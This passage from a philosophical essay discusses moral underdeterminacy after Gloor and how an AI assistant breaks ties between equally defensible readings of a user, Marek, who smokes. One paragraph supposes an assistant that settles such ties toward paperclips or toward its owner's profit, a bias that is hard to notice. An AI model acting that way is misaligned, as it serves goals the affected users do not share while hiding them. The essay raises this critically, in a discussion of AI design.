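Lukas Gloor, in *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, denies that open moral questions mean that anything goes. He expects experts to agree on some self-evident principles but diverge on other questions, even if they could consult a superintelligent oracle. Some would leave those questions open, and others would choose defensible answers, though not all the same ones. Since the oracle couldn't settle these questions either, what he calls underdetermined is closer to indeterminate.

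A commenter replies that experts might instead converge on the indeterminacy itself, by agreeing that some options have no ranking. Gloor doesn't accept this framing, but the two views seem compatible. Two people can agree that neither chess nor the violin is the better way to spend a life, and one can still choose chess and the other the violin. The reply doesn't undermine Gloor's main point that a person's own values needn't be as open as morality is.

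This variety would be easy to lose. A million smokers who each decided how to treat their own cravings would decide in different ways. If a company builds one defensible choice into a million assistants, every smoker gets the same answer, including those who would have chosen another that was just as defensible.

If two models of Marek are still acceptable once all the evidence is in, the choice between them is arbitrary in the sense that the evidence doesn't determine it, and no rule for combining models can change that.

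The choice need not be completely groundless. The assistant has a reason to choose something, because it must either place the order or not, and a reason to be consistent afterwards. Williams openly calls the judgement call itself groundless, but considerations other than evidence about Marek's wants can sometimes favour one model. He may have said how he wants the assistant to treat him. Or one choice may be easier to undo, since Marek can still buy tomorrow the packet that the assistant doesn't order today, but can't unsmoke a cigarette. (A man who really does live for the moment may not think much of that reason.)

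Designers have most control over whether the choice is accidental. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral question by picking whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. Each choice might be defensible by itself, but together they serve a goal that nobody affected by them shares. An assistant that settled such questions by picking whatever earned its owner more money would be more likely in practice and harder to notice. Tossing a coin would be impartial, but Williams thinks it callous when the stakes are high. The assistant also couldn't toss again every morning without risking another wasted course and carton. A designer can do better by writing down the tie-breaking rule, and the reason for it, before she knows whom it will favour. She can then check that renaming or reordering the models doesn't change the assistant's choice.
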